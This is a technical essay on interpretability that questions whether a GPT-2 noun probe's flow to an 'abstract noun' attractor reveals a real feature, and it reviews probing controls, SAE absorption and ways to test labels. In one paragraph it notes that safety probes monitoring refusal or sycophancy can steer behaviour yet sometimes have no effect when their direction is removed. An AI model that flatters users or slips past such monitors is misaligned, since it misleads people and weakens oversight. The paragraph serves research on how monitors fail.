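A rising network score doesn't guarantee a good probe either. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained part-of-speech probes on the language model Pythia-410M. They measured what share of the model's loss gradients lay in the space spanned by each probe's weights, relative to a random space of the same size. When they cut the training data to 1/64, the probes' accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, but their peak score on this measure roughly tripled. Subtracting the score of control probes, trained on a random label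 for each word, removed nearly all of the increase. This measure differs from the amplification score, but the result shows why a score computed from the network needs controls.

A defender could reply that lower accuracy might be a correction, because Harding's criteria imply that a probe matching the network's own noun variable should repeat the network's mistakes. Or the network may represent only abstract nouns, in which case the end point should still accept "freedom" but reject "bicycle". We can check both replies by looking at which tokens the end point gets wrong. Without that check, a defender could explain away any loss of accuracy.

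The cosine between the original probe and the end point would also help, but random directions are too low a baseline for it. In the image network that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied, the probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine of 0.44. So even a cosine of 0.4 between the noun probe and its attractor might mean only that the two directions respond to things that occur together.

### Four end points carry little information

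Four attractors can supply at most two bits, which isn't enough to identify a part of speech. *Counting trees* (2025) lists the 17 tags of Universal Dependencies, a common scheme for annotating grammar, and telling them apart takes log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. If we trained one probe for each tag, at least five probes would end at the same attractor.

The noun result is also only one observation. Suppose a probe that detects the network's noun direction always reaches the abstract-noun attractor, while any other probe is equally likely to reach each of the four attractors. The result is then four times as likely if the probe detects the noun direction as if it doesn't. A prior probability of 50% that the probe detects the noun direction would rise to 80%, and a prior of 20% would rise to 50%.

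This factor of 4 assumes that unrelated probes divide equally among the four attractors. The factor is at most 2 if half of them go to abstract nouns, but it could be as high as 10 if only a tenth do. Vaintrob doesn't say how the hundred thousand flows were divided among the attractors, and even those figures would describe activations rather than probes.

The factor is also smaller if other results would have counted as successes. Nouns often follow "the", so a noun probe ending there would also have been easy to explain. A researcher can avoid this by writing down the expected attractor before running the flow.

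A defender can accept the limit of 2 bits and ask for more probes. With equal basins, the chance of guessing the end points of eight different probes correctly would be about 1 in 65,000. The real chance would be higher because the probes aren't independent. For instance, a noun probe and an article probe point in roughly opposite directions. Vaintrob's 40-direction set would also help, since each end point could then provide up to 5.3 bits.

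### Nearly identical probes can end far apart

In the two-neuron example, probes that started 10 degrees apart ended at perpendicular attractors. If the noun probe started close to a boundary between two attractors' basins, its end point depended partly on which tokens happened to be in the training sample.

One could reply that most probes don't start near a boundary. Vaintrob describes the flow as confident, which suggests that this probe didn't, but no measurement supports this. Wang and colleagues also give some reason to expect stability, since their part-of-speech probes converged to almost the same space whichever random seed they used, while the control probes varied much more. To test whether the flow is stable, we could train 100 noun probes on different samples and run the flow from each. If all 100 reached abstract nouns, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such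 probes go elsewhere.

Resampling wouldn't test whether the choice of negative examples affects the end point, however. A probe trained to separate nouns from articles and one trained to separate nouns from verbs are both noun probes, but they may start far apart. It would be unsurprising if the first flowed away from "the", which is one of its negative examples. If the second ended somewhere else, we would learn more from the attractor about the contrast in the training data than about nouns.

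### Features the flow would leave

We can infer a feature from an end point only if the flow stops at features. Vaintrob concedes that it does not stop at SAE latents.

One reply is that SAE latents are a poor standard. Aitchison and co-authors (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs trained on the activations of trained models, at reconstructing activations and at producing latents that an automatic pipeline could explain. A latent with a clear label may therefore reflect the text more than anything the network learned.

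But this reply weakens the case for the amplification score. The main evidence connecting that score to features is that SAE latents score higher than ordinary activations, which is much weaker evidence if the latents aren't features.

Another reply is that the flow finds something more basic than a feature. Coarse SAE latents score higher than fine ones, so increasing the score may move a probe from a narrow property to a broader one, such as from "dog" to "animal". The end point would then describe a broad component of what the probe detects. That would be useful to know, but this explanation doesn't fit the noun result well, since "abstract noun" is a narrower category than "noun". High scores can also be misleading. The unpublished search for directions with the highest p suggests that maximising a property of features may produce directions that don't behave like features.

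### Directions of greatest variance

The noun probe may have ended at a direction in which activations simply vary a lot. Vaintrob reports that the top three principal components account for 0.838 of the norm of the six amplified and attenuated directions. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, three components would account for an average of 3/768, or about 0.004, of the squared length. If "norm" here means length rather than squared length, the random figure is about 0.06.

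The overlap may be less remarkable than that makes it look, because the right baseline depends on which space Vaintrob measured it in. The flow runs on whitened directions, and converting a whitened direction to a pattern stretches it along the high-variance directions. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1. The whitened direction (0.71, 0.71) weights them equally, but its pattern is (7.04, 0.71), with 99% of its squared length in the first coordinate. In general, for random whitened directions, the top components' share of the patterns' squared length will roughly equal their share of the variance.

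In GPT-2 that share may be very large. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports that the top ten principal components of GPT-2's activations can hold up to 97% of the variance, most of it in the first. So if Vaintrob's 0.838 is the overlap for patterns, it may be no higher than for random directions. If it is the overlap for whitened directions, the comparison with 0.004 is correct and the overlap needs an explanation.

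Vaintrob replies that high variance alone doesn't produce a high score, as the scores of random vectors showed. Vaintrob also reports that the attractors are more consistent than principal components, both within a model and between families of models. So variance might explain roughly where the attractors lie, but not why the layer amplifies them. To check, one could confine the flow to directions perpendicular to the top three principal components and see whether a noun probe still ends on nouns.

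The variance explanation and the noun label could also both be right. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (2019) found a strong correlation between nouns and the first principal component of word vectors, with verbs concentrated at the opposite end. Those vectors came from translation models and from word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, so the result may not hold for layer 6 of GPT-2.

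SAE research suggests a different label for the axis that runs from "the" to abstract nouns. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. In both GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2 2B, these latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. In one Gemma pair, one latent fires on words that carry a lot of meaning, while the other fires on proper nouns and on function words such as "the", "in" and "a". Because proper nouns are on the same side as "the", this pair doesn't separate nouns from other words.

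If GPT-2's axis is similar, a probe for common nouns would flow to the abstract-noun end because common nouns carry meaning. Verb and adjective probes would probably go there too. Vaintrob's label comes from the top-activating tokens, which show only one extreme of the direction.

Opposite attractors don't have to be two features either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) attributes the pairs of dense latents to the constraint that strengths be non-negative. An SAE must then use one latent for the positive part of a variable and another for the negative part, and the pairs disappear when strengths can have either sign. The amplification score has a similar asymmetry, because it puts only components above a positive threshold in the high group. If we sorted activations by the component's absolute value, v and −v would have the same score. "The" and abstract nouns could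 then turn out to be two ends of one variable.

### Word frequency

That variable might be word frequency. "The" is the most common word in English, and most abstract nouns are far rarer. Wang and colleagues found that a linear probe explained 89% of the variation in log frequency for tokens outside its training set. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* found frequency in the top two principal components of BERT and XLNet, two other language models. So GPT-2 could well have a frequency direction close to its main directions of variance.

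*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) provides some evidence against this. In the models it examined, a fixed vector added just before the output shifts predictions according to word frequency, and the activations before that step are almost perpendicular to this frequency direction. But this result concerns the frequency of the word the model is about to predict, at the end of the network. Layer 6 could still represent how common the current word is, along a different direction.

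The cosines between the attractors also suggest that frequency isn't the whole explanation. Spaces are very common, so the whitespace attractor should lie close to the "the" attractor if frequency determined both, but their cosine is only 0.06. The whitespace attractor also has a cosine of 0.26 with the word-continuation attractor, although word fragments are mostly much rarer than spaces.

We could separate frequency from grammar by using words for which the two predict opposite results. "Time" and "people" are common nouns, while "amid" and "beneath" are fairly rare prepositions. "Time" should have a larger component than "amid" if the end point responds to nouns, and a smaller one if it responds to rarity.

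### The missing experiment

To interpret the noun probe's end point, we need to know where other vectors end up, and the flow takes little enough compute that we can run it on thousands of them.

| Starting vectors | What their end points would show |
|---|---|
| Noun probes from 100 different samples | How reliably noun probes reach the abstract-noun attractor |
| Probes for the other 16 parts of speech | Whether that attractor is specific to nouns |
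| Probes for rare against common words | Whether frequency alone leads there |
| Probes trained on shuffled labels | Where a probe goes when its labels mean nothing |
| Random directions | How large each basin is |

Two ways of shuffling the labels would be useful. Shuffling them across individual tokens leaves the probe nothing to learn, so it mostly fits noise. Giving each word one random label lets the probe succeed by memorising words, as in Wang and colleagues' controls. If probes trained on shuffled labels reached abstract nouns as often as the noun probes did, the noun result would not be evidence that the noun probes detect nouns.

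The researcher should also compare the flow with a simpler rule that picks the attractor with the highest cosine to the starting probe in whitened space. In the two-neuron example, this rule agrees with the flow except when the probe starts in the quarter of the circle opposite both attractors. If the two also agree for nearly all probes in GPT-2, a list of four cosines would give the same answer as the flow and also show how close the other attractors were. Where they disagree, held-out accuracy would show which attractor is the better noun classifier.

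Measuring accuracy along the path would test the argument about noise. At each step, one would record the vector's held-out accuracy, its amplification score and its cosine with the starting probe. If a short flow removes noise, accuracy should rise before it falls, most visibly in a probe trained on few examples. One could train a noun probe on 1/64 of the labels, move it by a short flow, and check whether it gets closer to the probe trained on all the labels. If it does, the flow would be recovering information that otherwise takes more labels.

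The whole experiment should be repeated on a layer with random weights, to see how much of the pattern comes from the text and the architecture. With 20 kinds of starting vector, 100 examples of each and 100 steps per flow, the main run would take about ten trillion arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in under an hour.

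## Do language models have a noun feature?

A noun probe can lead to a noun feature only if the network has one. Language models certainly hold information about nouns, because linear probes can predict a word's part of speech from the models' activations with over 95% accuracy. There is much less evidence for a single direction that represents nouns, partly because "noun feature" can mean at least four things.

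### Four properties called "noun"

If each word in the sentence "The dog really wanted freedom" is one token, a noun feature might respond to the nouns, "dog" and "freedom", or to the tokens just before them, "The" and "wanted". It might respond to all content words, which carry most of a sentence's meaning, but not to function words such as "the" and "of". Or it might respond only to abstract nouns, such as "freedom".

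| Token | Is a noun | Comes before a noun | Is a content word | Is an abstract noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | no | yes | no | no |
| dog | yes | no | yes | no |
| really | no | no | yes | no |
| wanted | no | yes | yes | no |
| freedom | yes | no | yes | yes |

No two columns are the same. A noun probe is trained on the labels in the first column, but a direction for another property can still match many of them. Suppose a fifth of tokens are nouns, half are content words, and a quarter of the nouns are abstract. A perfect abstract-noun direction would get 85% of the labels right, even though it misses three-quarters of the nouns. A perfect content-word direction would get 70%, which is worse than the 80% from labeling every token "not a noun".

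"Comes before a noun" is probably the most directly useful of the four for a network trained to predict the next token. It also suggests another interpretation of the axis between Vaintrob's "the" and abstract-noun attractors. "The" usually comes shortly before a noun, while most nouns don't come before another noun, so the axis might run from "a noun is coming" to "this is a noun". Its top-activating tokens could look much the same as if it ran from function words to content words.

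Even the first column depends on who labels the words. Universal Dependencies tags common and proper nouns separately, so one noun probe may count "London" as a noun and another may not.

### How much can a probe memorise?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure how well a probe can do by memorising each word's tag. For each distinct word, Hewitt and Liang drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence.

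These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| First layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
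| Second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags but more than 20 on the random ones, which is a good reason to keep probes linear. The last row is more worrying for a noun probe, because probes on untrained layers were nearly as accurate as those on trained ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained layers rely more on word identity, while those on the second layer rely more on something ELMo has learned.

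Memorising should be even easier for a noun probe, which has two labels instead of 45. A linear boundary in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's activations, can usually fit random binary labels on up to about 1,500 points. So if each word's activations were close together, a probe could memorise arbitrary labels for roughly the 1,500 most common words, which make up well over half of ordinary text.

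*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because control tasks remove ambiguity. "Play" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the task leaves out the cases where the word alone doesn't determine the tag.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the probed model has random weights. So this accuracy depends on how clearly the activations show which word is present, as well as on how well the probe memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. It reports that this measure, unlike selectivity, doesn't require careful tuning of the probe.

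Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part of speech in the same way, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) presents selectivity as a standard check on a probe's accuracy.

### Removing part of speech

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a network uses the part-of-speech information it contains. They worked with BERT, which predicts blanked-out words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to predict part-of-speech tags from BERT's activations, removed the directions the classifier used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a new classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common tag. Then they checked how often BERT's output layer still predicted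 the right word.

With 12 broad tags, the procedure deleted 240 of BERT's 768 dimensions at the blanked-out words. Word accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3%, while deleting 240 random dimensions lowered it only to 54.6%. So BERT's predictions depend heavily on something in the directions the procedure deleted.

The deleted directions may also contain properties that correlate with part of speech. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags back to a retrained output layer, and accuracy rose to 66.5%. This is above the original level because BERT couldn't determine the tag of a blanked-out word with certainty. The recovery therefore can't establish that the procedure removed only part of speech.

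Accuracy fell far more on function words than on nouns. It fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions. On nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%, and random deletion accounted for nearly half of that drop. In some sentences BERT now predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" where it had predicted "and", "of" and "a". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, noun and verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982. BERT seems to have lost much of the distinction between content words and function words.

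In a separate test, Elazar and colleagues removed one distinction at a time. Removing "noun or not" lowered overall accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 0.5 to 0.9 for the random deletions and 5.9 for "determiner or not". The loss for nouns could be small even if BERT had a perfect noun direction and used it all the time. English has thousands of nouns and only a few dozen determiners, so knowing that a missing word is a noun does little to identify it.

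This test also concerns the word that BERT has to predict. In GPT-2, which predicts the next token, the closest equivalent is whether the current token comes before a noun, but a noun probe usually learns whether the current token is a noun.

Later layers can also recover some of the deleted information. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, without blanking out any words, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The deletion removes only what a linear classifier can read, so later layers can apparently rebuild the tags from what remains. If deleting a noun direction at one layer has little effect on a network's output, this recovery may be part of the reason.

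### Neurons for grammar

Gurnee and colleagues looked for grammatical properties in individual neurons. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to a few neurons from an MLP layer. The fewer neurons a probe needs, the more concentrated the property is. They trained probes on 1 to 256 neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Part of speech was about equally concentrated at every model size, whereas programming languages became more concentrated in the larger models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that even the smallest models learn part of speech because it is so useful for prediction. This gives some reason to think results from GPT-2 small might carry over to somewhat larger models.

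The neurons they found didn't match grammatical categories neatly. In the largest model, one neuron responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive verbs. Another responded to every passive verb, but also to neighbouring prepositions and to some participles that describe nouns. A model's closest equivalent to "noun" may therefore leave out some nouns or include other words.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret such mismatches using precision, the share of a neuron's activations that fall on the right category, and recall, the share of the category that activates the neuron. High precision with low recall suggests that the feature is narrower than the label, and low precision with high recall suggests that it is broader. With the proportions assumed earlier, a direction that perfectly detects abstract nouns would have 100% precision and 25% recall on nouns, and one that perfectly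 detects content words would have 40% precision and 100% recall. Their accuracies, 85% and 70%, would be less informative on their own.

Researchers could also use sparse probes to look for neurons that predict the next token's part of speech. Gurnee and colleagues suggested this but didn't try it.

### Why an SAE might lack a noun latent

Vaintrob suggests that the noun result may answer the "previously-mysterious question" of why SAEs have no noun latent. In a footnote, *in search of natural features* calls this absence folklore that "people know and tell each other", so it isn't a well-documented finding.

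Searching a catalogue for the word "noun" doesn't answer the question either. Neuronpedia lists a GPT-2 small latent labelled "references to parts of speech, particularly nouns and adjectives", but it seems to respond to writing about grammar rather than to nouns. The latent is active on only 0.015% of tokens, and it makes the model more likely to write words such as "noun", "adjective" and "pronouns".

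The frequency of nouns does not by itself explain the missing latent. SAE training penalises a latent each time it is active, and a noun latent would be active on perhaps a fifth of all tokens. But each activation also makes the reconstruction more accurate, so a common latent can lower the total loss just as a rare one can.

The results of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) in *A is for Absorption* support this. They trained a small SAE on artificial data with four features, one of which was present in 25% of the examples. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly, including the common one.

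They then changed the data so that a second feature, present in 5% of the examples, occurred only with the common one. The latent for the common feature stopped responding whenever the second feature was present, and the second feature's latent now represented the sum of both features. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general one.

Absorption happens because it lowers the penalty. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the latents' strengths, and the activation at "dog" is n + d, where n is a noun direction, d is a dog direction, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE with a latent for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along n + d reconstructs the same activation at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41, or 0.59 lower each time "dog" appears. The same applies to "table" and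 "freedom", so a large enough SAE could represent most nouns without a noun latent.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S", but it wasn't active on "short", where a latent that responds to that word was active instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as strong on this token, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

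To see whether that contribution mattered, the researchers switched off the "short" latent while the model was spelling the word. This affected the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other latent. But if they removed the latent's component along the probe's direction beforehand, switching it off had no significant effect. So the model was using first-letter information that the main latent had missed.

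Absorption appeared in every SAE in the study, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. No SAE latent classified first letters as well as an ordinary linear probe did. The lack of a noun latent is therefore only weak evidence that the network has no noun direction. If absorption is why the latent is missing, the latents for "dog", "table" and "freedom" should all share a component along that direction.

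However, absorption shouldn't completely remove a noun latent, because it relies on the specific feature always coming with the general one. A latent for the word "play" can't include the noun direction if it also has to represent "play" as a verb. An SAE might therefore have a leftover noun latent that mostly responds to ambiguous words used as nouns. Its top-activating tokens would look unrelated, and someone labelling the latent could easily miss what they have in common.

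### Latents that are active on many tokens

SAEs do have latents that respond to very common properties. Sun and colleagues compared the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B (those active on more than a tenth of tokens) with part-of-speech tags on about 200,000 tokens. They measured how well each part of speech predicted whether a latent was active, using the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

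Individual word classes mostly predicted the latents poorly. The best grouping put nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in one class and everything else in another. Sun and colleagues call the first class "meaningful words", essentially the content words in the table above. This grouping reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers.

An AUC of 0.8 can come from quite a loose match. Suppose half of all tokens are content words and a latent is active on a quarter of tokens. If 95% of the tokens where it is active are content words, and 65% of the remaining tokens are not, the AUC is the average of 95% and 65%, or 0.8. Yet the latent is inactive on more than half of the content words.

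Nouns and proper nouns together also predicted some latents fairly well, and verbs alone did worse. Some latents may respond more to nouns than to other content words, but nouns make up a large share of content words, so they would partly predict any content-word latent. One latent responded selectively to proper nouns.

So the best evidence from SAEs supports a distinction between content words and function words, not between nouns and everything else. This agrees with the damage Elazar and colleagues saw in BERT, and with the content-word interpretation of Vaintrob's axis.

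Sun and colleagues also checked whether dense latents represent the first principal component. One opposite pair matched it, with a cosine above 0.75, but that pair was hard to interpret and wasn't in the content-word group. In Gemma, the direction of greatest variance therefore appears to differ from the content-word distinction. If GPT-2 is similar, variance alone would be a less likely explanation for the abstract-noun attractor.

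The comparison with GPT-2 is incomplete. Gemma's content-word latents are mostly in the first five of its 26 layers, while Vaintrob worked at the sixth MLP layer of a 12-layer model. Sun and colleagues found the opposite pairs in GPT-2 at layer 11, and they sorted latents into types only in Gemma.

Their best evidence that dense latents aren't a by-product of SAE training also comes from another part of the network. At layer 25 of Gemma, they deleted the directions of the dense latents and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. But at that depth, many dense latents concern the first letter of the next token or how uncertain the model's prediction is. Repeating the experiment in the early layers would test the content-word latents more directly.

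## How can a label such as "noun feature" be tested?

A direction's label usually starts as a guess based on a list of tokens. Researchers can test the guess in several ways, but a label can pass any one of these tests and still be wrong or reveal very little about the network.

### Top-activating examples

The examples that most activate a feature can suggest different labels depending on which collection of text they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four collections through BERT and listed the ten from each that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event. Those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of a pocket,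 a coat or a briefcase.

Two annotators agreed that the sentences shared a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions, and 14% of the lists of randomly chosen sentences. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

This happens partly because BERT gives similar activations to sentences on similar subjects, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to come from the same cluster. Each collection also occupies its own part of activation space, so the top sentences in a new collection come from a different cluster.

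Bolukbasi and colleagues used one activation per sentence, while a noun probe uses one per token. But tokens form clusters too, so a random direction in GPT-2 small might also produce a coherent list. The abstract nouns at the top of Vaintrob's list would be better evidence if we could compare them with the lists for a hundred random directions.

A label can also be tested across the whole range of activation. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five equal groups, from least to most activating, and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single collection of sentences, the count rose or fell steadily for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four collections. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would have a steady trend in one collection, and almost none would in all four, so a few directions do seem to have a stable meaning.

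### Scoring a written label

Top-activating tokens can't show that a label is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. Of six pictures, it responds to two dogs and a cat, but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The labels "pet" and "animal" both fit every picture that activates the neuron. Only the other three pictures, which contain animals but don't activate it, show that "animal" is too broad. Similarly, the labels "abstract noun", "noun" and "content word" fit a list of tokens like "freedom" and "justice" equally well.

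Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a label. They took correct labels and either removed half of the positive examples, making the label too narrow, or added an equal number of false ones, making it too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five did so reliably, including the correlation between label and activation, and the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R.

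Accuracy failed as a measure of how well a label fits because most directions are rarely active. Suppose a direction is active on one token in a thousand, and a label covers those tokens plus an equal number of others. The label's accuracy is 99.9%, but its F1 score is 0.67 because the direction is inactive on half the tokens the label covers.

The choice of examples can also make a good score less reliable. Researchers often score a label on a mixture of top-activating and random examples to save work. Correlation fell for 99.9% of the labels that were too broad with evenly sampled examples, but for only 60% with the mixture.

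An SAE has too many latents for people to label, so researchers often use language models for both labelling and scoring. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to read texts in which a latent is active and write a description of the latent. The model then predicts, from the description alone, where the latent is active in other texts. In "detection" scoring, it identifies the texts that contain an activating token. In "fuzzing", some tokens are marked, and it predicts whether they are the ones that activate the latent. The score is an AUC.

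In the study of SAEs on random weights mentioned earlier, the researchers replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each matrix, and scored 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. Among the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, so a random baseline could be more informative for GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters.

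The descriptions of the random networks' latents may have been correct. A random network still gives each token its own recognisable activation, so an SAE can find latents that respond to a single token, and these are easy to describe. In trained networks, latents in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, but in the random ones they didn't.

Some of these single-token latents got labels that mentioned nouns. One latent in a mostly random network responded to the word "tasks", and its description included "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished". Another responded to the letters "lat", including in "latimes" and "superlativeness", and its description began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives". A latent whose machine-written label mentions nouns may therefore have nothing to do with grammar.

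Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing scores with those from randomised networks, and measuring how abstract a latent is. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. *in search of natural features* cites their result as a reason to distrust methods that depend heavily on data, but it would also be useful to compare the paper's own attractors with those from randomised networks.

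One can also randomise the SAE instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this by fixing some of an SAE's weights at random values, or by keeping its directions close to random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.87 for their labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Their single latents matched known concepts nearly as well (0.69 against 0.72), and they were equally good at making targeted changes to a model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

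The result is less damning for the SAEs whose directions stayed close to random ones, because those directions only had to keep a cosine of 0.8 with their starting points. A direction can do that and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen feature perpendicular to its starting point, which is a close match in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. But the versions with completely fixed parts could not adjust those parts at all.

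### Steering

If a label describes a property the network uses, changing the component along the direction should change the output to match. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods detect a concept and steer a model towards it, using 500 concepts, two Gemma models and training examples written by a language model. Another model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

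| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, as the distinction between filters and patterns predicts. Choosing an SAE latent for its accuracy also greatly improved detection without improving steering. Counting the words in a text detected concepts nearly as well as the probe did, partly because machine-written examples tend to repeat telltale words.

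Well-labelled latents don't necessarily steer well either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and ranked them by label score and steering score. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when they selected the latents that most changed the model's predictions, which also steered best.

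Steering can still expose a bad label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied a latent in Llama 3.1 that was labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A test that measured only how much the model wrote about coffee would not have shown this. The results of steering also depend on its strength and the layer. In their examples, steering at early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering at late layers often did little.

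### Sufficiency and necessity

If adding a direction to the activations reliably produces a behaviour, then a large enough push along that direction is sufficient for the behaviour, but the network may not normally rely on it. To test whether the direction is necessary, we remove the activations' component along it and see whether the behaviour stops.

A direction can pass the first test easily and fail the second. Suppose a network represents nouns along a direction n, and a probe's direction v has a cosine of 0.3 with n. Adding 20v to an activation adds 6 along n, which may be enough to change the output. But if the activation is 5n and we remove its component along v, the component along n only falls from 5 to 4.55. Steering harder can make up for a poor match, but removal can't be strengthened in the same way.

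This gap appears in safety probes, which researchers use to monitor behaviour like refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In several families of open models, adding the direction of an accurate probe changed the behaviour, but removing that direction sometimes had no effect. Neither logistic regression nor the difference of means was always the better way to find the direction. The difference of means can fail when the two groups of examples also differ in something like formality or sentence length, because removing the direction may mostly remove that other difference. For a noun probe, the other difference might be word frequency.

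The result of a removal test also depends on how we remove the component. In the earlier two-channel example, x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d and the probe is w = (1, −1). The usual method subtracts the component along w, which leaves (s/2 + d, s/2 + d), so each channel contains half of the signal. If we instead subtract the probe's output times its pattern, (w · x)(1, 0), we get (d, d), which contains none of the signal. A removal test on a logistic noun probe should therefore use the pattern as well as the weights.

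Removing a direction that the network uses can have no effect, even when the removal is done correctly, because a second copy of the information may exist elsewhere or later layers may rebuild it, as BERT's did with part of speech. A failed removal test is therefore a reason to doubt the label but doesn't disprove it. A successful test needs to be compared with the removal of other directions, because deleting almost any direction with a lot of variance will do some damage.

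### Splitting a probe into latents

An SAE can help show which properties a probe combines. We saw earlier that each latent contributes its strength times w · dᵢ to the probe's score. To explain why nouns score higher than other tokens, we can add up the differences:

gap in average score ≈ sum of (w · dᵢ) × (average fᵢ on nouns − average fᵢ on other tokens)

If most of the gap came from latents for "the", "of" and commas, the probe would mainly be detecting the absence of function words.

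The other option is to train a probe on the strengths f instead of the activations, with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of latents. If one of them responds to capital letters, we can delete it and measure how much accuracy the probe loses. But a short list represents nouns poorly if absorption has spread the noun direction over thousands of latents for particular words.

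The method has had mixed results on steering vectors. Conmy and Nanda decomposed steering vectors for GPT-2 XL and found that a single anger latent gave a better trade-off than the original anger vector. Their results for the wedding vector were less clear.

A more serious problem is that SAE latents may not be the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of a few of 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the most common features, which is somewhat reassuring for a property as common as "noun". For a rarer property, the latents in a decomposition might add up to the right score without any of them matching a feature of the network.

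We should at least check how much of the probe's score the sum accounts for. If the latents explain only half of the gap in score between nouns and other tokens, the information the probe uses may be in the half that the SAE missed.

### Testing the noun probe

We can apply these tests to both the original noun probe and the direction where it ends up. We should use the filter form of each to read scores and the pattern form to steer. It also helps to decide beforehand whether names and words like "running" count as nouns, since a vague label is hard to refute.

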